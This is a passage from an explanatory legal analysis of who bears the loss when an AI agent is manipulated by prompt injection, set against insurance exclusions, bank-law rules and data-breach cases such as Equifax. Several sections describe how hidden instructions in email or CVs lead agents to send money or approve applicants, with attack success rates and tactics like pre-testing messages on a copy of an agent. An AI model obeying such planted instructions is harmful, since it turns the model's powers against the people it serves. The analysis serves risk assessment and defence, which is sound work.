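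For a claim by the client, the most relevant policy is professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance, which covers mistakes in a professional's work. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from it. Berkley, for example, has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, and defines AI broadly enough to include much older software. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion also covers a breach of any duty concerning the use of AI, which is what the client would allege.

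Three better-known exclusions took effect in January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, wrote them for general liability insurance. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI. They would matter to the pharmacy but probably not to the accounting firm, since general liability insurance does not usually cover a purely financial loss. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that the office's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but that nobody yet knows how many insurers have added these optional exclusions.

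Even with an absolute exclusion, the insurer may have to pay something. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* notes that courts interpret exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. The firm could argue that the claim is not really about AI, because letting a human clerk pay a new supplier without a telephone call would have been equally careless. That argument might persuade a court to make the insurer pay the firm's lawyers, but it is less likely to make the insurer pay the million dollars, because the agent did send the money. No leading case has tested these exclusions.

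Most insurers have neither expressly covered nor expressly excluded AI. Hinton summarises a study by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that this leaves cover possible but makes disputes more likely. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect specialised AI policies to grow as cyber insurance did. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that insurers have mostly not priced the risk from AI agents and that exclusions are becoming more common. Abraham and Sharkey may be right about the long run, but that would not help a firm whose policy was renewed in 2026 with an AI exclusion.

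Some cyber insurance policies leave part of the loss with a policyholder who hasn't repaired a known flaw. Chubb's Neglected Software Exploit Endorsement, an addition to its cyber policies, gives the policyholder 45 days to repair a flaw after it is published in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021) explains that even a well-run company may need time to test a repair. After 45 days, the policyholder bears a growing share of any loss the unrepaired flaw causes, with increases at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days. Chubb's summary doesn't give the percentages at each step. The endorsement is not in every policy, but Chubb may add it for customers with poor repair habits.

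Under this schedule, a company knows in advance how delay will affect its cover, whereas a jury decides after the event whether the company waited too long. But the schedule works only if the flaw has been published and the customer can install a repair. A few AI weaknesses have an entry in the database, such as EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The accounting firm's agent has a more general tendency to follow instructions in email. There may be no entry or repair for that, so the 45 days might never begin.

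A company's knowledge of a weakness can also cause trouble when it applies for insurance. In 2015 the insurer Columbia Casualty went to court to avoid paying for a data breach at Cottage Health System, partly because the hospital group had stated that it regularly checked for and maintained security patches. *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026) connects that dispute with a September 2026 survey of 1,300 security leaders, in which 54% said their organisation at least sometimes knowingly left serious flaws open. The figure was 66% at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more. The company that commissioned the survey sells software components designed to avoid such flaws, so it benefits from alarming results. An accounting firm that told its insurer that a person approved every payment, and then let its AI agent pay without approval, would risk the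 same kind of dispute.

### How bank law divides the loss

American bank law has long dealt with thieves who disappear, and it divides losses without assigning the thief a percentage of them. The main rules are in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with variations.

Section 3-406 covers forged and altered cheques. Suppose a company leaves its blank cheques and signature stamp in an unlocked drawer, and a thief uses them to forge a cheque. If the company's carelessness substantially contributed to the forgery, it cannot hold the forgery against a bank that paid the cheque in good faith. If the bank was also careless, for example because a clerk ignored an obvious sign of fraud, the company and the bank divide the loss according to how much each one's carelessness contributed. This is the reallocation formula, dL/(d + v), with the bank in the deployer's place.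 A bank three times as responsible as its customer bears 75% of the loss, regardless of how much the forger was at fault.

Section 4A-202 covers electronic payments by businesses and does not divide losses by percentage. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders. If a thief then sends an order in the customer's name, the customer generally bears the loss, provided that the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. Otherwise the bank must usually refund the money. A judge decides whether the procedure was reasonable, considering what the bank knew about the customer's usual payments, what alternatives it offered and what similar banks do. Under the next section, the customer can still avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's own people or systems.

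In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a building company's login details to withdraw more than $588,000 over several days. The bank's software flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings or told the company. A federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. Two years later, in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth*, another appeals court left a customer to bear a $440,000 loss from theft because the customer had turned down the bank's offer to require two people to approve each transfer.

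These rules probably would not let the accounting firm pass its loss to the bank, because the payment was made through the firm's own login by an agent the firm had authorised to make payments. They are more useful as an analogy for the claim between the firm and its client. If the firm had offered to phone the client before each payment and the client had refused because the calls were a nuisance, *Choice Escrow* would suggest the client should bear the loss. If the firm's software had flagged the payment and nobody had looked, *Patco* would suggest the firm should bear it.

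No court is known to have used either section to divide the loss from a manipulated AI agent. The analogy is also weaker for victims who never dealt with the deployer. A bank's business customer can compare security procedures and choose one before losing any money, but a stranger whose data a manipulated agent leaks has no such choice.

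## What has happened to organisations that left a known software flaw unrepaired?

The phrase "known-vulnerability doctrine" describes a pattern across negligence suits and regulation rather than a single legal rule. An organisation's delay in repairing a software flaw it knew about counts against it under different laws for different reasons. In a US negligence suit, knowledge of the flaw helps victims show that a break-in was foreseeable. Regulators treat the delay as a failure to keep people's data secure, and can fine the organisation or negotiate a settlement.

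A fine normally goes to the government. A regulator can often impose one without proving that the flaw caused anyone's loss, but a victim who sues for negligence has to prove that it caused theirs. The size of a fine is therefore weak evidence of what a deployer would owe the victim of a manipulated AI system.

### How a flaw becomes officially known

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the supplier, which may already put the supplier on notice. The supplier or another authorised body then gives the flaw a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). In CVE-2017-5638, for example, 2017 is the year and 5638 identifies the flaw. Ideally, the supplier releases a repair, or patch, at the same time as the details. Users can then protect themselves, but attackers can also study the patch to learn how to break into systems that don't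 have it yet.

In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. A directive ordered federal civilian agencies to repair these flaws by set dates, but those that missed the dates faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

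CISA replaced that directive on 10 June 2026. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control of the system?

CISA gives federal civilian agencies 3, 14 or 60 days to patch a flaw, depending on its risk, and lets them leave the least dangerous flaws until the next scheduled upgrade (VPN Central, *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*). The three-day deadline applies to exposed systems with a flaw that attackers already use, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching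 by Risk*). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for suppliers to adopt matching rules.

CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Some deadlines for addressing flaws are already only a few days long. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a CISA order giving federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

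These deadlines do not bind private companies, although CISA encourages them to follow a similar policy. A claimant's lawyer could cite a three-day deadline as evidence of what security specialists think is feasible. The company could answer that the same directive allows weeks to repair many flaws, and that a court should ask which group this flaw was in.

### Equifax

Equifax, a US credit reporting company, collects financial information about hundreds of millions of people. In 2017 it did not repair a flaw in Apache Struts, free software used by the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. The table draws on the claimants' allegations, which the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia summarised in *In re Equifax, Inc., Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2019). The entries for 8 and 10 March come from *Data Protection* (2018), a report by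 Congress's auditors, the GAO, that SecureWorld quotes.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Someone reports a serious flaw in Apache Struts |
| 7 March | The Apache Software Foundation releases a free patch and urges all users to install it |
| 8 March | The US government's computer emergency team publicly identifies the flaw |
| 10 March | Unidentified people scan Equifax's systems for the flaw and find a vulnerable server |
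| 13 May | Hackers begin using the flaw to reach personal data |
| 29 July | Equifax's security team notices suspicious traffic |
| 30 July | Equifax takes the website offline |
| 7 September | Equifax announces the breach |

The main intrusion at Equifax began 67 days after the patch came out. Hackers took information on nearly 150 million Americans, including about 145 million Social Security numbers. Equifax had circulated the government's warning among its staff but never installed the patch. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Equifax's security team had ordered staff to patch vulnerable systems within 48 hours, but nobody made sure that they did. Equifax had chosen the right precaution and failed to carry it out, whereas senior managers in the World Trade Center case considered the precautions and rejected them.

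Consumers sued, and Equifax asked the court to dismiss the case. On 28 January 2019, Judge Thomas Thrash let the negligence claims continue. Equifax had argued that the hackers' crimes relieved it of liability. Under Georgia law, that argument fails if the defendant had reasonable grounds to expect such a crime. The consumers alleged that Equifax had watched hackers break into Target, Anthem and Experian, had suffered earlier breaches itself, and had ignored experts who warned that its security was dangerously weak. Thrash found these allegations sufficient. He compared the case to a lawsuit against a property owner who had reason to expect an attack on a visitor.

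In this part of the ruling, Thrash relied on Equifax's general knowledge of the danger and did not mention the Struts warning. That helps victims, because general warnings may be enough to defeat the superseding cause defence. The specific warning would probably have mattered more at trial, where the claimants would have had to show what a reasonable company would have done between March and May.

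Thrash also rejected the argument that the claimants could not trace particular frauds to this breach because so many other companies had lost data. He thought accepting it would create a perverse incentive, since each company could point to the others' failures. He also found that the economic loss rule did not protect Equifax, because the company had an independent duty to safeguard the data. But he dismissed a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which restricts when an agency may "furnish" a credit report. Equifax had not furnished the data, however careless the company had been, because hackers had stolen it.

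The most vulnerable part of the decision was its finding that Equifax owed a duty. Equifax relied on *McConnell*, in which a Georgia appeal court had found no general duty to safeguard personal information. According to Midpage's *In re Equifax Inc*, Thrash distinguished that case because the claimants said Equifax had known of a foreseeable risk and failed to take reasonable measures. He also cited an older statement that everyone in Georgia owes a duty "to all the world" not to create unreasonable risks. Four months later, Georgia's Supreme Court disapproved of that statement in its own ruling on *McConnell*. But *McConnell* arose because a state employee had emailed people's details by mistake, so there was no attacker and no ignored warning. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* in 2023, a federal appeals court applying Georgia law let an employee sue his employer after a ransomware attack,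 partly because the employer could have foreseen the attack. The law on when a company owes this duty is still developing, and other states have their own rules.

Thrash had assumed the allegations were true, and no jury ever ruled on them. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million and up to $700 million to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and most of the states. The maximum included $425 million for consumers, $175 million for the states and $100 million for the bureau. The consumers' class action settled at the same time through a $380.5 million fund, which combined the regulators' initial $300 million for consumers with lawyers' fees and expenses. The $700 million figure in Brookings' *Why the FTC is telling companies to patch Log4j vulnerabilities* is therefore the maximum, and it comes to less than $5 for each of the 147 million people affected.

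### The Log4j warning

In December 2021, a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a computer by getting such a program to record a specially written line of text. Sophos' *FTC threatens legal action over unpatched Log4j and other vulns* notes the flaw's similarity to the one in Struts, which also let outsiders send text that a server would process as instructions.

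Federal agencies had until 23 December 2021 to deal with the Log4j flaw. On 4 January 2022, the FTC warned private companies and their suppliers that they had a duty to take reasonable steps against known software vulnerabilities. It said it would use its "full legal authority" against those that exposed consumers' data by failing to do so. The warning covered Log4j and "similar known vulnerabilities in the future", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Warns Companies to Remediate the Log4j Vulnerability*. The FTC cited Equifax as an example of the possible cost of failing to act.

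The FTC's warning was a blog post and created no new law. Hunton's *FTC Puts Companies on Notice That Failure to Identify and Patch Instances* explains that the FTC relied on existing statutes, including Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but some courts let them use it in a negligence suit as evidence of how a reasonable company should behave. Some courts even treat a violation as negligence in itself, and Judge Thrash let a claim of that kind continue against Equifax.

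A company that ignored the warning would find it hard to claim that it had never heard of Log4j, but it might not have known that its systems used it. Suppliers often build the component into other products, so a company could run dozens of copies without having deliberately installed any. The FTC expected companies to search for it, and a company that searched carefully but missed one copy would have a much better defence than one that never searched.

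### Tuckers and South Staffordshire Water

In 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the criminal law firm Tuckers £98,000. Attackers had encrypted the firm's files in August 2020 and published confidential court papers. In January 2020 Citrix had released a patch for a critical flaw in the remote-access software the firm used, but Tuckers did not install it until June.

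Legal Futures' *Top criminal law firm fined £98,000 for cyber-security "negligence"* reports that the ICO placed "primary culpability" on the attacker but said Tuckers had given the attacker weaknesses to exploit. The ICO also criticised the firm for not requiring a second login check, which it called a "comparably low-cost preventative measure". The ICO was setting a fine and had no loss to divide, so its phrase can't be converted into a percentage of fault, though a jury that used the phrase would probably assign the attacker more than half.

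The regulator never established how the attacker got in. Tuckers argued that someone who had used the Citrix flaw before June would probably not have waited until August to attack. That is plausible, but attackers sometimes wait much longer. Attackers got into South Staffordshire Water's computers through a phishing email on 11 September 2020 and apparently did nothing more until 17 May 2022, 20 months later.

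The ICO's *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026) is a more recent decision. Attackers eventually published personal data about 633,887 customers and employees on the dark web. In May 2022, two of the servers that control access to the company's network still had no patch for ZeroLogon, a flaw that lets an intruder quickly gain wider powers and that had been public since August 2020. The ICO accepted that the attackers had not used the flaw to get in, but found that they had exploited it once inside.

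The company might have limited the damage even without that patch, but its other defences were weak. It ran no internal or external vulnerability scans between September 2020 and May 2022. In December 2021 its security contractor was monitoring only 5% of its systems. Some machines ran Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2015. The company began to investigate only when its computers slowed down in July 2022. A senior official called the missing controls "established, widely understood and effective" in the ICO's statement, *Fine of nearly £1m issued against South Staffordshire Plc* (2026).

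The ICO found the company negligent and calculated the fine in steps. It took 15% of the £17.5 million legal maximum because it judged the breach moderately serious, and multiplied the result by 0.85 to reflect the company's size:

$$£17{,}500{,}000 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 = £2{,}231{,}250$$

It then took off 20% for the company's cooperation and its help for victims, another 10% for reasons that are partly blacked out, and 40% for settling early. This left £963,900, or about £1.52 for each person whose data appeared on the dark web. No published step reduces the fine on the grounds that the attackers were more to blame, although a court using several liability would make that reduction.

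None of this money compensates the victims. Leigh Day, the law firm representing them, reports in *Lawyers of data breach victims welcome almost £1 million fine* (2026) that more than 6,500 customers are claiming compensation separately. The company could dispute causation, which hardly mattered to the fine, by arguing that the ZeroLogon patch would not have kept the attackers out. The claimants would then need to show that the patch would have stopped the attackers from reaching so much data. However, the company has admitted breaking data protection law, and the claimants can also rely on its other failures.

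Regulators can fine suppliers too. In 2025 the ICO fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million for failings that included inadequate patching, after a ransomware attack in which criminals took data on nearly 80,000 people. Advanced was the first company the ICO had fined as a "processor", one that handles personal data for other organisations, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider*. The fine could matter to an AI company that reads and stores its customers' email, but it doesn't show how a court would divide a loss between supplier and customer.

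### A hacker's crime in EU data protection law

The EU's highest court has considered whether an organisation can avoid paying compensation because a hacker did the damage. In July 2019, the media reported that someone had hacked Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data about millions of people. Many of them sued for the distress of fearing that criminals would misuse the data (SCL, *CJEU rules that fear of a possible misuse of personal data*, 2023). Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred several questions to the EU court.

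Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that breaks the rules must compensate people who suffer damage as a result, unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an organisation does not avoid liability merely because a third party carried out the hack, but can avoid it by proving that its own breach of the rules did not cause the damage. The court also held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that the organisation's security was inadequate.

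The decision helps victims most by placing the burden of proof on the organisation, which must show that its security was appropriate (also covered in Dissent, 2023, *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That Fear May Constitute*). In an American negligence case, the victim has to prove that the security was not appropriate, usually with documents that only the defendant holds. An unexplained delay in installing a patch is therefore riskier for an organisation in the EU, because silence or missing records count against it.

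The judges also held that fear of misuse can count as damage if the victim proves that fear, so a claimant need not wait for somebody to steal their identity. They did not consider whether a court may reduce the award by a percentage for the hacker's fault. The GDPR would cover the accounting firm if it operated in the EU and its agent leaked clients' personal data, but whether the GDPR would cover a simple theft of money is less clear.

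### Why hackers seldom receive a percentage

No reported data breach verdict appears to have assigned a percentage of fault to the hackers, mainly because most of these cases settle before trial.

A company that loses data about millions of people risks an enormous award. If a jury had given each of Equifax's 147 million victims just $100, the company would have owed $14.7 billion. A trial would also have shown the public which employees received the warning and what they did with it. The claimants had reasons to settle too, since many could not easily prove a financial loss and an appeal court might have decided that Equifax owed them no duty. Judge Thrash refused to dismiss the negligence claims in January 2019. Equifax filed its formal answer on 25 February, according to the *Class Counsel Declaration ISO Motion for Attorney Fees* (2019), and the parties announced a settlement in July.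 They could settle by agreeing on a sum of money, without deciding the hackers' share of the fault.

If the case had gone to trial, Equifax could probably have asked the jury to assign a share of the fault to the hackers. Georgia's Supreme Court had held in *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012), which concerned an attack at a hotel, that juries could assign fault to an unidentified criminal. The claimants could not realistically have collected the hackers' share. US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the hack in 2020, and none of them has stood trial.

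Courts have come closer to dividing losses in disputes over diverted payments. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford*, a hacker got into a car dealer's email account and sent false bank details to another dealer, which was buying 20 cars and paid about $736,000 into the hacker's account. In 2018 the Sixth Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether each dealer had taken reasonable care. If both had been careless, it was to divide the loss in proportion to their fault. It would assign no percentage to the hacker, as under the bank rules on forged cheques.

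In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), a lawyer received an email that tried to divert his client's $63,000 settlement payment. He recognised the fraud but did not warn the company that was about to pay. The company then received false instructions too and sent the money to the thief. A federal judge in Virginia held that the company did not have to pay again, because the lawyer had a specific warning of the fraud and did not pass it on. His client therefore bore the loss. The same reasoning would count heavily against the accounting firm if it had spotted one false invoice and said nothing to a client who was about to receive another.

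Both decisions concern contracts between two parties who had agreed on a payment, so they don't show what a jury would do if someone who had no contract with the defendant sued.

### Two statutes about known flaws

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024), from 11 December 2027 manufacturers of software and connected devices must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also deal with new vulnerabilities without delay during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The fine for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

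The Act applies to companies that make products, not to businesses that only use them, so it would not require the accounting firm to install anything. It also does not cover every online service. Its main effect on a dispute over a manipulated agent might be on the evidence, because a supplier that has formally reported an exploited flaw cannot easily deny later that it knew about it.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals more directly with who pays. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims. Under section 4, the policy can exclude or limit cover for an insured person's own injuries if the accident resulted directly from that person failing to install an update they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if the car would be unsafe to use without it.

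If an insured person neglected an update, the insurer still compensates a third party but can then recover the money from that person, to the extent the policy allows.

Suppose a hacker uses an old flaw to make a self-driving car swerve into a cyclist, causing a loss of £200,000. The owner had ignored three messages about a safety-critical update that would have prevented the attack. The insurer pays the cyclist in full and can recover the money from the owner if the policy says so. The cyclist does not have to find the hacker or wait for a jury to divide the fault, and the owner's knowledge affects only who finally bears the loss. No reported decision appears to have applied section 4, and Parliament wrote it for cars, but it is a good model for other AI systems that can harm strangers if their deployers must carry insurance.

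### What courts and regulators weigh

Four considerations recur in these decisions: how long the organisation had known or should have known about the flaw, what repairing it would have cost, how much damage it could do, and whether anything else protected people in the meantime.

| | Equifax | Tuckers | South Staffordshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without the patch | 67 days before the main intrusion | About five months | About 21 months |
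| Cost of a precaution | The patch was free | A second login check was comparatively cheap | The missing controls were well established |
| What the flaw allowed | Running commands on a server that led to personal data | Getting into the firm's network | Quickly gaining wider powers inside the network |
| Other protection | Nobody noticed the hackers for 11 weeks | No second login check | No scans, and 5% of systems monitored |

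Courts have not set a number of days after which a delay becomes careless. CISA's shortest deadline is three days, the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme allows 14 days for critical patches, and Chubb's insurance endorsement allows 45. All three organisations in the table took longer than even the 60 days in CISA's directive, so their cases offer little guidance on how to judge a company that took three weeks.

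A free patch can still be expensive to install. A company may need to test it, shut down a service or replace old equipment that the patch would break. The *Carroll Towing* formula explains why a short delay for testing can be reasonable and a long one careless. Suppose that an unpatched flaw carries a 0.1% chance each day of a $1,000,000 loss. Waiting five days adds an expected loss of about $5,000. If installing the patch without tests would probably cause $20,000 of disruption, the company should wait. But 67 days of exposure carries an expected loss of about $65,000, and the tests don't take 67 days. (These figures are invented, and the daily risk often rises sharply once criminals have learned how to use a flaw.)

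Severity affects both the likely loss and how quickly a reasonable organisation would act. CISA's four questions help distinguish a flaw that gives strangers control of a public website from one that is hard to exploit on an isolated machine. A court could reach a similar result without following the directive. The number and vulnerability of the people affected also matter. The ICO took into account that some of South Staffordshire's customers were on a register for people who needed extra help.

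For an organisation that could not install a patch quickly, the strongest defence is often interim protection, such as disconnecting the system, restricting what it can do or watching it more closely. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that removing a system from the internet can change a federal agency's patching deadline, since outsiders can no longer reach the flaw. Equifax took its website offline the day after it noticed the hackers, which suggests that it could have done the same in March while staff looked for the vulnerable software.

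The same approach could be applied to the accounting firm. Suppose the agent's supplier disclosed a flaw that let hidden text trigger payments, and released a free update on 1 March. If the firm had neither installed the update nor restricted the agent by the time of the theft on 10 May, its position would be much like Equifax's. If it had switched off the agent's power to make payments on 2 March and was still testing the update, the same delay in installing it would look reasonable.

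Many AI systems run on the supplier's computers, so customers have no repair to install. Microsoft, for example, fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant, without any action by customers. In such cases, the supplier is mainly responsible for any delay. But until the flaw is fixed, a customer who knows of it can usually still decide whether the AI agent may send money.

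## Is a weakness that cannot be fully repaired the same as an unrepaired flaw?

Equifax could have closed the hole in its website by installing a free patch. An accounting firm whose AI agent sometimes follows instructions hidden in email has no such option, because nobody has found a complete repair for prompt injection. Both organisations know an attack may come, so neither gets much help from the superseding cause defence. But to show breach, Equifax's victims could point to the patch and how long it had gone uninstalled, whereas the firm's client must identify some other precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken.

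No court appears to have decided what reasonable care requires against a weakness of this kind.

### Why there is no patch

Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on websites. A badly written website inserts visitors' text directly into its database commands, so a visitor can add commands of their own. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

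In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because a language model does not separate instructions from data. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. A job candidate can therefore hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve him, and the model may do so.

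Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a second program that looks for attacks. These measures make attacks succeed less often, but David C describes them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be dealt with as thoroughly as SQL injection was. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. These are forecasts that a new kind of model could prove wrong.

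David C would rather treat the problem as a "confused deputy", a program that uses its powers on behalf of an attacker who lacks them. The thief cannot make payments from the client's account, but the firm's agent can. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and therefore advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow. This matters legally because the deployer, though unable to repair the model, usually decides which tools the agent has and can limit how much money it can send.

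### How often attacks succeed

The best public figures on resistance to manipulation come from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an automated attacker planted malicious instructions in material the model had to read. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of these attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. When the attacker instead posed as a user trying to override the operator's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts.

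Outside testers have found higher attack success rates when they allow several attempts. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks that people devised in public competitions, with help from AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks are designed to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI, and those for Anthropic's come from The Decoder.

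| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The two companies' results may not be strictly comparable. OpenAI reports on 1,810 selected attacks, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports on 37 scenarios, and the safeguards around the models may have differed. But each company's newer models did much better than its older ones, and the improvement continued through September 2026. Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 in every setting Anthropic tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 in every prompt injection test.

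Some tests have found no successful attacks. For example, attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. This result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model would face, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce 129 failures out of 129 about one time in twenty.

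The risk also depends greatly on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. A firm therefore can't reliably judge the risk from its invoice agent by a figure for coding. If the agent uses several models, Millendorf warns, its defences may be only as good as those of the weakest. A customer who chooses one model may also sometimes get another. In some of Anthropic's products, a safety filter can pass a request meant for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's prompt injection tests take account of this.

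These percentages don't measure the chance that a particular company will lose money. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which count successful attempts in artificial environments. Many real criminals are less skilled than the testers, and many companies will never receive a well-made attack. But a criminal can also make more than 15 attempts.

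### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt has probability p of success and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one works. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, the result is about 63%. The table also applies the formula to the failure rates that OpenAI measured for its two models.

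| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The formula can greatly overstate the danger from a persistent attacker on a single target, because it assumes that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt, and in practice it does. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have had a better than 78% chance of succeeding by the eighth attempt, and near certainty long before the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The likely reason is that some attacks are far easier than others. The easy ones succeed early, and many of the later attempts are spent on tasks where the model keeps resisting.

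The 0.21% rate can also understate the firm's risk. A criminal may be able to test messages on his own copy of a widely sold agent and send the firm only the one that worked. The chance that the firm's agent falls for that first email could then be far higher than 0.21%, and the firm would have no earlier failures on record.

A criminal can also make one attempt on each of many victims. If an email has on average a 0.21% chance of fooling an agent and goes to 10,000 of them, the expected number of successes is 21. That holds even if the attempts are not independent, though the successes may then come in clusters, since agents built on the same model may all resist a message or all follow it. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes that, if the attack works, compromises every agent that summarises it.

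For the accounting firm, then, the rate per email is only part of the probability in the *Carroll Towing* formula. It also needs an estimate of how many malicious emails it will receive in a year and how good they will be. (Whether the firm should have known the published rates is a question about notice.)

### Reasonable care without a cure

The *Carroll Towing* formula, as Judge Hand wrote it, works for a precaution that would remove the whole risk, but most precautions against prompt injection remove only part of it. The better comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the reduction in the expected loss:

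$$B < P_0L_0 - P_1L_1$$

Here P₀ and L₀ are the probability and size of the loss without the precaution, and P₁ and L₁ are the same quantities with it. A payment limit mainly reduces the size of the loss, while human approval mainly reduces its probability.

Suppose criminals send the firm 20 malicious emails a year, and each has a 0.05% chance of making the agent pay out $1,000,000. The chance of a theft in a given year is then about 1%, and the expected yearly loss is about $10,000. The table compares four options, each considered alone. All the figures are invented.

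| Option | Yearly cost | Expected loss that remains | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent to $50,000 a day | $1,500 | $500 | $9,500 |
| Require a person to confirm each new or changed bank account | $4,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Separate untrusted text from the power to pay | $12,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Do not use the agent | $60,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

On these figures, a firm that took no precautions was careless. It should at least have set the limit or required confirmation, but it did not have to rebuild the agent or give it up. Giving it up would be expensive because the firm would lose the staff time the agent saves. Returning to human clerks would also bring back the risk that a clerk falls for a false invoice.

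The value of a precaution depends on which others are already in place. Once the limit is in place, the expected loss is only $500 a year, so it would not be worth spending another $3,000 to confirm small payments. If a thief then got $50,000 out of the agent, the firm could say that it had known of the risk, dealt with it sensibly and been unlucky. That defence should succeed under negligence law, which does not require anyone to eliminate a risk.

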